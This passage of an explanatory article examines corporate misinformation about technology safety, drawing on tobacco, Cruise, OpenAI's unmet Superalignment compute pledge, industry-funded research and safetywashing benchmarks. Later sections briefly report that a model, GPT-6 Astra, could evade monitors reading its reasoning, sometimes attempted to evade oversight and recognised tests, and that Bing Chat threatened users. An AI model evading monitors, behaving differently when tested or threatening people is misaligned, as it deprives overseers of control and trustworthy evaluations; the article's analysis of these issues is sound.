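# Mobilising against corporate misinformation about the safety of technologies

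## What corporate misinformation about safety is, and why people organise against it

Corporate misinformation about safety is false or misleading information that a company spreads about the dangers of what it makes or sells. Tobacco companies spread it about cancer, and some fossil fuel companies spread it about climate change. Campaigners, employees, investors, journalists and public lawyers have organised against such claims, and some of them now use the same methods against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

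Large companies have more to gain from spreading misinformation than ordinary people do, and more means of spreading it. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a review by the body that advises the US government on scientific questions, lists the features that give misinformation more influence, including an authoritative source, powerful amplifiers, a large audience and deliberate, organised production. A corporate campaign can have all of these at once. The review recommends that universities, researchers and civil society organisations work together against systematic campaigns to mislead the public, citing the joint effort against the tobacco industry as a model. It also names some non-profit organisations, alongside corporations and communications firms, among those that have run such campaigns.

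### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the speaker knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation spread with the intent to deceive. Researchers use both words loosely. A review of health research, cited by the National Academies, found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms.

The National Academies' committee left intent out of its definition of misinformation. Intent is a property of the speaker rather than the statement, outsiders often cannot establish it, and a false assurance about a dangerous drug harms a patient just as much if the salesman believed it. The distinction between misinformation and disinformation still matters to people who want to hold a company to account, because it determines what they have to prove. Evidence about the product can show that a claim is false, but showing disinformation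 also requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, which is usually in the company's own files.

The committee counts a scientific claim as misinformation if it conflicts with the weight of accepted evidence "at the time", so a company that repeated the best science of its day did not spread misinformation, even if the science later changed. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), an article in the journal *Information*, also includes claims that only later turn out to be false. Under that definition, one side of every open debate is already spreading misinformation, but nobody yet knows which. The committee's definition is more useful for accusing a company, because a critic can apply it on the day the company makes the claim.

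### Four kinds of statement

Critics apply the word "misinformation" to at least four kinds of corporate statement, which call for different evidence.

The simplest kind of corporate misinformation is a false claim of fact. Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, misled regulators, doctors and patients by claiming that the drug was not addictive and was safe and effective for chronic as well as acute pain. The National Academies describe this as one of the most consequential industry disinformation campaigns in the research literature. Studies of patients can settle whether a drug is addictive, so critics of such a claim know what evidence to look for.

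A company can also mislead with true statements by leaving out an important fact. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a San Francisco company, ran over a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, failed to detect the woman underneath it, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator described the accident but left out the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), employees had tried to show the regulator the full video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise gave the regulator a copy that same day but did not correct the written report or a later one. It eventually admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000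 fine, in a deal that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years.

The omission was easy to prove in that case because the regulator had asked for a description of events after the crash. Without such a request, it is less clear what counts as a misleading omission, since every statement leaves something out. The National Academies' committee argues that calling information misleading requires evidence that it gave people a false belief, and that the same words may inform one reader and mislead another. It gives the example of a newspaper headline that correctly reported that vaccinated people made up most COVID deaths. Most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated, but opponents of vaccination took the headline to mean that the vaccines did not work.

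Promises raise another difficulty, because a promise is neither true nor false on the day someone makes it. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

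The wording of the pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or next to nothing until a large final instalment. Because the team lasted less than a year, even the most generous reading does little to defend OpenAI, unless the company later gave the computing power to similar work elsewhere. To call the pledge disinformation, a critic would have to show that OpenAI's leaders meant to break it when they made it, and none of this shows that they did.

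Company leaders also offer optimistic opinions on unsettled questions. In the 2010s Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, publicly expressed scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Experts at the time disagreed even about whether safety tests would work. Baum recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that a superintelligent system could trick its testers into believing it safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought developers could test a system before it became capable of such deception.

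An opinion of this kind is not misinformation under the National Academies' test, because there is no accepted weight of evidence for it to contradict. It becomes misleading if the speaker presents the question as settled or withholds contrary evidence. A campaigner who presents catastrophe as certain is also being misleading.

Some disputes that look factual are about values. Doctors who favour starting breast cancer screening at 40 and doctors who favour starting at 50 have accused each other of spreading misinformation and giving unethical advice, although the data support either policy, depending on how someone weighs missed cancers against false alarms. A company and its critics could also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking.

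### Where the idea comes from in AI

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation, published two papers that applied this history to AI. The institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises the earlier one, in which Baum distinguished intellectual from politicised scepticism. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the subject better, while politicised scepticism is doubt voiced in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funding. A single statement can do both, so the distinction is harder to apply in a real debate than to define. Baum's main precedent was the tobacco strategy, which presents the science of a product's harm as unsettled to prevent government regulation.

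Baum found little of this in AI at the time. Some researchers seemed to profess doubt about superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and some companies showed hints of politicised scepticism, though not to any significant extent. Nobody was running advertising campaigns. A survey Baum drew on covered 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains), and only two of them dismissed concerns about the technology's risks. But Baum expected politicised doubt to succeed if it came, because uncertainty about a technology that does not yet exist is hard to resolve, and many of the experts best placed to resolve it work for the organisations that would build it. Baum also saw that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so escape regulation.

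The case for acting early therefore rested on the record of other industries more than on anything AI companies had done. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, the follow-up, Baum proposed five ways to prevent misinformation:

1. Educate prominent voices, such as scholars, celebrities and journalists, who will pass on what they learn.
2. Create reputational costs for people who spread misinformation.
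3. Mobilise against institutional misinformation, which would most likely come from companies that develop AI and have an interest in seeming safe and good for the world.
4. Focus media attention on constructive debates, meaning open questions with two serious sides, so that journalists do not stage a contest over established facts.
5. Establish legal requirements, with the tobacco case *United States v. Philip Morris* as the precedent.

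Baum expected less from the law than from the other four, because courts are slow and much of the correct information about a future technology cannot yet be determined.

The preference for prevention over correction comes from psychology. In the experiments Baum cites, people heard a story, such as one about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, and were then told that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues attribute this to memory's need to stay stable while also keeping up with the world, which leaves outdated information in the background, where it fades only gradually.

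These experiments are good evidence that misinformation still influences people after it has been corrected, but they are not evidence that any of the five proposals works. Baum conceded that ideas for prevention were "inevitably more speculative". Prevention is harder to study in a laboratory than correction, because it depends on how companies, newspapers and courts behave rather than on what happens in individual minds.

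Baum also did not assume that all the misinformation would be reassuring. People deeply concerned about catastrophe have their own motives for believing that superintelligence is coming. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the second paper, points out that false beliefs could lead people to build a dangerous system, or to abandon a well-designed one that could have prevented some other disaster.

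### When a misleading claim pays

Several of Baum's proposals work by changing what a company stands to gain or lose. The economist Gary Becker supplied a way of writing that down. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the value the offender puts on money, the expected utility is

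EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, utility is just money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Measured against an honest alternative worth nothing extra, the offence pays when Y is greater than pf. Putting a company's misleading claim in place of the crime gives the deterrence condition. The claim pays when

B > p(R + L)

Here B is the company's gain from people believing the claim, in extra sales, investment or freedom from a regulation, and p is the chance that someone exposes the claim as misleading. R is the reputational loss that follows exposure, in customers, staff and investors, and L is the legal loss, in fines, damages and costs. Becker's analysis covered offences from robbery to tax evasion, but many misleading claims break no law, so reputation needs its own term.

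Suppose a claim is worth $100m to a company, and exposure would cost it $500m in reputational and legal losses. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost is $50m and the claim is profitable. At 30%, the expected cost is $150m and the claim loses money. The company breaks even when the chance of exposure is 20%, which is the value of the claim (B) divided by the reputational and legal losses (R + L). If the chance of exposure stayed at 10%, the losses would have to exceed $1bn to deter the claim. Cruise's $500,000 fine alone would not deter a claim worth $100m even if exposure were certain.

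Different forms of action work on different terms.

| Form of action | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing and disclosure duties | p | Inside evidence makes exposure more likely |
| Testing claims and comparing them with company records | p | Critics can show that a claim is false |
| Pressure from customers, employees and investors | R | Exposure costs the company more business and staff |
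| Counter-advertising and advance warnings | B and R | Fewer people believe the claim, and more think worse of the company |
| Lawsuits and enforcement | L and p | Courts add penalties and can force out documents |

Companies can also shift the terms in the opposite direction. The people who spoke to Kahn about OpenAI stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested shares, and this kind of fear lowers p.

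In the condition as it stands, doubling the chance of exposure has the same effect as doubling the losses. Becker showed that this holds only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Those who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment, while those who dislike it respond more to the severity. Early studies of seven felonies in the United States usually found that probability had the larger effect, which fits the old judicial view that certainty of detection matters more than severity. However, company directors may not respond as burglars and car thieves do, and these studies don't establish whether campaigners should try to raise the chance of exposure or the losses that follow it.

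The most important thing the formula leaves out is probably delay. The gain arrives at once, but the losses may take years. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year will value a $150m loss ten years away at about $58m today, which makes the claim in the example profitable again. The executives who made the claim may also have left by the time the losses arrive.

Some executives believe what they say. They think there is nothing to expose, so they put p close to zero whatever campaigners do, and the threat of a penalty has little effect on them. Baum's first proposal, education, suits them better, though people tend to resist information that threatens their self-image or livelihood.

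Gains can also outlast exposure. The condition assumes that the company keeps all of B even after the truth comes out. If exposure wiped out the gain, the break-even chance in the example would fall from 20% to about 17%. A court can sometimes take back money, but it is much harder to undo a lead over more candid competitors or the benefit of years without a regulation.

Finally, campaigners who make careless accusations weaken the incentive to tell the truth, because honest companies can be accused too. If a truthful company has a 15% chance of suffering the same $500m loss through a mistaken or dishonest attack, then misleading the public at a 30% chance of exposure adds only 15 percentage points of risk. The expected cost of that added risk is $75m, which is less than the $100m gain, so the misleading claim is profitable again.

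## How companies mislead the public about safety

A company that misleads the public is less likely to be caught if it avoids claims that anyone could prove false. American cigarette companies did this in the 1950s. When researchers linked smoking to cancer, the companies only had to persuade people that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused the disease, not that cigarettes were safe.

### The tobacco strategy

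The first solid evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in medical journals in 1950. Two years later *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for ordinary Americans, ran an article called "Cancer by the carton", and demand for cigarettes soon fell. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares how tobacco and technology companies fund universities, reports that the cigarette companies privately accepted the findings.

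In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the threat of regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings that smoking was harmful directly. John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

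In 1954, tobacco companies publicly called for more research in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. The companies accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health.

The tobacco companies then paid for research through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. It gave grants to independent scientists at universities and medical schools. By 1986 it could truthfully claim to have provided more than $130m and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, and much of the research was good.

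However, most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla say the people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous. They preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, or studies of the basic biology of cancer that left out tobacco. The grants were also useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received them.

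A company can select results in this way without any scientist cheating. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research was sound and important, but it drew attention away from cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction".

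Cigarette companies also found people to speak for them whom the public trusted more, such as professors. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* describes how, by the 1970s, the companies were secretly funding social scientists to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking. Under Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris International looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) lists front groups, which appear independent but take a company's money or direction, among the industry's seven key tactics.

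Some of this activity looked like public service. *Harmful Marketing* describes a tobacco industry campaign that supposedly helped parents stop their children from smoking. The industry ran it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and it was really aimed at politicians. Voluntary agreements had a similar purpose. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British-based tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew its agreements were ineffective. The industry promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

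The last part of the strategy exploited other people's efforts to be fair. Reporters usually quote both sides of a dispute, so an industry that can always supply a dissenting scientist can make lopsided evidence look evenly balanced. Expert committees are vulnerable too. When the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, was preparing a report on less harmful tobacco products, it invited the tobacco companies to contribute as stakeholders. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of documents released through litigation, this made the industry and the "health establishment" look like two legitimate sides that needed a mediator.

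### Sugar, oil and chemicals

The sugar industry used some of these methods before the tobacco companies did. It had set up its own research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that the sugar industry devised many of the methods and that they passed directly to the tobacco industry.

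Oil and chemical companies used the same methods in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case the industry promoted biased science and told the media there was not enough evidence to act. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". ExxonMobil's own researchers had accurately forecast warming since the late 1970s. Fossil fuel companies also sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which shifted attention from fuel producers to consumers.

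### Company money in technology research

Technology companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked for grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, then widened the search to include fellowships during training and past jobs.

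| Professors | Direct funding, among those with known sources | Direct funding, among all | Any financial tie, among those with known history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 29% (77 of 267) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 36% (48 of 135) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 39% (19 of 49) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The higher percentages exclude professors whose websites gave too little information. This probably inflates them, because one listed award was enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded required a reasonably full CV. If the CVs are complete, between 29% and 73% of all the professors had taken direct funding.

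Professors who wrote about AI ethics were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. The table is therefore good evidence that companies pay for a lot of AI research, but not that they single out potential critics. It also includes money from any point in a career, so an internship ten years before someone's first ethics paper counts as a financial tie.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money distorts research whatever the funder intends, because academics learn which questions attract grants. They do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academics. They point out that the tobacco companies' intentions are known only because lawsuits forced out their documents, and that nothing comparable exists for technology. They also admit to choosing the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after early readers could not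 see how funding might sway research. That is a reason to be careful with the comparison, since it would provoke the same reaction even if it were inaccurate.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a narrower measure and found a much smaller number. They counted only papers that acknowledged industry funding, in a set of about 49,800 from ten leading AI conferences. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The two studies are compatible, because a professor can take one grant from Google and write many papers without it. But a reader who sees only the 84% figure would overestimate how many papers companies have paid for.

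Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how funding can bias a field even when every scientist in it is honest. Researchers already differ in their methods and interests, and a company can fund only those whose work tends to suit it. Those researchers then publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else's work. The field changes even though no scientist has to change their views. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

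Choices in the design of a study can have a similar effect. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, published research on the platform's benefits for well-being, it used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) A later collaboration between Meta and academics tested whether leaving Facebook affected how people voted in the 2020 US election. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of things tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers reported the effect as not significant, though it would have counted as significant under the threshold Meta used for benefits. The correction was good practice. The problem is the inconsistency between the two studies, which could have arisen without anyone planning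 it.

The best evidence of a slant in technology research comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure, but only 20% of the articles showed any such tie in print. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work, where evidence against a platform's design would be likely to appear.

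They could not tell whether companies had changed what scientists studied or had supported scientists who were already studying those topics. They also disclosed that two of them belong to a research centre that has taken money from Microsoft, which suggests that people in the field without ties to companies are hard to find.

Medical journals have sometimes refused industry-funded research, as when the editors of *PLoS Medicine* announced in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) that they would no longer consider research with tobacco company support. Technology journals would find this policy harder to adopt. An independent laboratory can buy cigarettes in a shop and study them, but researchers often need a company's permission to see how its platform or AI system behaves in use. A ban on research with company ties could therefore also end some of the most useful work.

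### "Deny and delay" in AI policy

Some policymakers and researchers want governments to delay far-reaching AI regulation until there is better evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this with the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of earlier industries. It asks readers to guess the subject of unlabelled quotations. One is from a doctor who told Congress at a 1965 hearing on tobacco that it "should take no action" without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress, who opposed a Californian AI safety bill because "current evidence suggests otherwise".

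They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not mention the company positions of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta and the others had co-founded technology firms. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name them.

The complaint about undisclosed positions is fair, but the matching quotations are much weaker evidence, because an honest person who thought a risk unproven would use the same words. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had published a report on the dangers of smoking, so the doctor was asking for evidence that Congress already had. Evidence for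 an AI catastrophe, by contrast, consists mostly of argument, forecasts and laboratory tests.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence matters, and warn against treating everyone who asks for it as an industry ally. Their main argument is that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, but is a reason to pass process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence. It governs how developers go about their work, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks.

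Companies already hold much of that evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an explanation of what caused it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue them. A company with no duty to keep records may therefore be legally safer if it doesn't write its concerns down.

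The usual objections are that such rules burden developers and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the large developers have already promised to do the most expensive parts, and that if the information leads to stricter rules, it will be because people found it persuasive. The first reply is weaker than it looks, given what happened to OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, and it does not help small firms. The second is convincing. It also gives campaigners a practical way to tell real doubt from stalling, which is to ask whether a company that wants more evidence supports rules that would produce it. A company might have good reasons to oppose a particular rule, but if it opposed all of them, its claim to want more evidence would be hard to believe.

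### Safetywashing

Environmental campaigners accuse a company of greenwashing when it presents itself as better for the environment than it is. Safetywashing is the equivalent for AI safety. A company can safetywash by reporting a real improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety, even if all the numbers it reports are accurate.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and some benchmarks are presented as measures of safety. The researchers first combined chat models' results on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. This score accounted for about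 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% would mean they were identical.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
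| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore track general ability at least as well as ordinary ability tests do, and a company could raise its "safety" results by training a bigger model. More capable models tended to do worse on the last two. Ren and colleagues suggest that a test of a model's knowledge of ethics is likely to measure capability, while a test of how it tends to behave may not. However, they advise checking each case.

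If the correlation is high, a better result is no evidence of safety work beyond what the company would have done anyway to sell a better product. The improvement may still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to ask about medicine, whatever the reason. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The study measured how easily the tests could be abused rather than how often companies abused them, although it criticises Google DeepMind for presenting one ability-driven bias test as a safety measure.

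The models in that study are now several generations old, but later researchers have found further problems with the tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for predefined risks. It also found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude reply and instructions for making a weapon as equal failures.

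Pass rates also ignore how often people ask for something. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. These rates look similar, but hateful requests are nearly three times as common. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused hateful request in 15,000. These estimates don't account for how serious each failure would be.

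Major laboratories still often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress when they release a model, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the same method of checking claims against evidence to academics, auditing what published papers claim about the abilities of AI models.

### Why AI companies warn about their own products

The comparison with tobacco is weakened by the fact that AI company leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology, which cigarette companies did not do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI, and by the autumn of 2026 company leaders were suggesting that developers coordinate to slow progress. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

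AI companies also publish damaging findings about their own models, whereas tobacco companies kept equivalent findings in their files until lawyers obtained them. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers told it to try. OpenAI also conceded in its launch material that the model still sometimes attempts to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

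The simplest explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them, as Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Many of these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Independent experts are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10% or higher. Alexander also argues that such a plot would be foolish, and warning of extinction is indeed an odd way to avoid regulation.

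The early warnings are the strongest evidence that concern about AI is sincere, because people gave them before the AI companies existed and so can't have meant to raise those companies' share prices. The survey is slightly weaker evidence, because worried researchers may have been more likely to answer it, and academics without company jobs may still have company grants. But a company can be sincere about the danger of AI in general and still make inaccurate statements about other things.

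Kayser-Bril sees warnings of AI catastrophe as a distraction. Before 2023, official documents on AI risk covered problems such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. On this view, talk of future catastrophe made present harms seem small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. It also advertised their product, because a system powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably be useful to businesses.

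The sequence of events does not show that the warnings caused the change. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), the March letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and collected over 30,000 signatures. Kayser-Bril does not measure whether attention to extinction reduced attention to discrimination, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story than secretly agreed on one.

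Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. These counts show which words OpenAI prefers, but they are limited evidence of which issues it emphasises, because an article can discuss bias or privacy without using the word "ethics", and "safety" can refer to a present harm.

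Companies may also warn about AI in general while reassuring people about the product they are selling. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". (An "aligned" system pursues the goals its developers intend.) OpenAI said in its launch post that in a test of whether models would exceed their permitted scope, Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

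The safety overview was less comforting. It found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall, but it also included the finding about evading monitors. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was "deeply worried" that a model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra recognised tests so often that Apollo's results were of limited use. The 0% figure may therefore be unreliable, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. Sol's 48% was also measured without its normal safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if Astra was tested without them too.

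This third reading fits the Astra launch better than the other two, and it does not require guessing what executives privately believe. But a general warning and a specific reassurance can both be true, since future systems might be very dangerous and Astra might still be safer than Sol. OpenAI's admissions about oversight also count against a simple version of this reading, because they were bad news about a named product and some appeared in the launch material. Critics can still check whether a company's headline claims omit something important that the company discloses in its technical documents.

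Companies may also act against their own warnings. In August 2026 the American campaign group Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). The companies' spending on elections also raises the question of whether they act against their warnings. Such conduct does not make the warnings false, but it makes them a poor guide to what regulation the companies will accept.

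### Whether campaigners overstate the risk

Many critics think the exaggeration comes from the people warning about AI, whether or not they work for a company. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics accuse these campaigners of putting probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, drawing a faulty analogy with nuclear weapons and making absolute claims without admitting uncertainty. Critics also say the campaigners have diverted money and attention from people whom AI systems are already harming. Campaigners reply that their opponents often use insults instead of arguments, and that nobody yet has a method for keeping very capable systems under human control.

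Campaigners have conflicts of interest too. When the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company dismissed the work because Oracle, a Google rival, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google was making their own argument about industry money. If funding is a reason to read Google's research with care, readers also have reason to check who pays for research against Google, including when the funder is a donor convinced that AI will end in disaster.

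Comparing companies to the tobacco industry can itself mislead if it treats disagreement as a sign of guilt. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likens the AI industry's conflict of interest to that of tobacco and oil companies, and defines "AI risk denial" as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. Yampolskiy reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and calls doubt about future systems scepticism because the evidence about them is weaker. But Yampolskiy also discounts the views of AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. People who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be worried about it already, so their consensus is weaker evidence than the consensus among doctors about smoking.

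Critics have also used the comparison with tobacco to make nearly opposite accusations. Yampolskiy uses it to argue that the industry plays down how dangerous AI could become. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) uses it to argue that AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us" to sell their products, and warns about the myths that make computers seem intelligent. The history of tobacco is a good reason to suspect a company that profits from being believed, but it doesn't show whether that company is making AI sound too safe or too powerful.

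## Getting inside information out: whistleblowers and disclosure duties

Outsiders can rarely tell from the public record whether a company is misleading people about safety, because the best evidence is usually in the company's own files. An outside laboratory can test a cigarette, but only the maker knows what its own researchers found and which results it withheld. In AI, even the product is partly hidden, because customers can question a model but cannot see the tests it failed before release or the versions the company keeps for its own use.

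*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry. Drawing on lessons from consumer products such as tobacco and from the energy industry, it argues that governments should use companies' expertise but also be able to verify their safety claims independently. It recommends whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and duties to publish information.

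Company records usually come out because an employee leaks them, an opponent in a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over, or a law requires the company to disclose them. A leak can be quick, but it contains only what one person could reach and thought important. A lawsuit can bring out far more, including documents that put the damaging ones in context, though it may take years. Disclosure duties don't depend on anyone risking a job, but they produce only what lawmakers thought to ask for, in the company's own words. Cruise's legally required crash report, for example, left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

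### The tobacco papers

In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired a paralegal named Merrell Williams to sort the internal papers of Brown & Williamson, then one of the largest American cigarette companies. The firm was preparing to defend the company against lawsuits. Williams began smuggling papers out, copying them and returning the originals. By the time the firm laid him off in 1992, he had copied about 4,000 pages.

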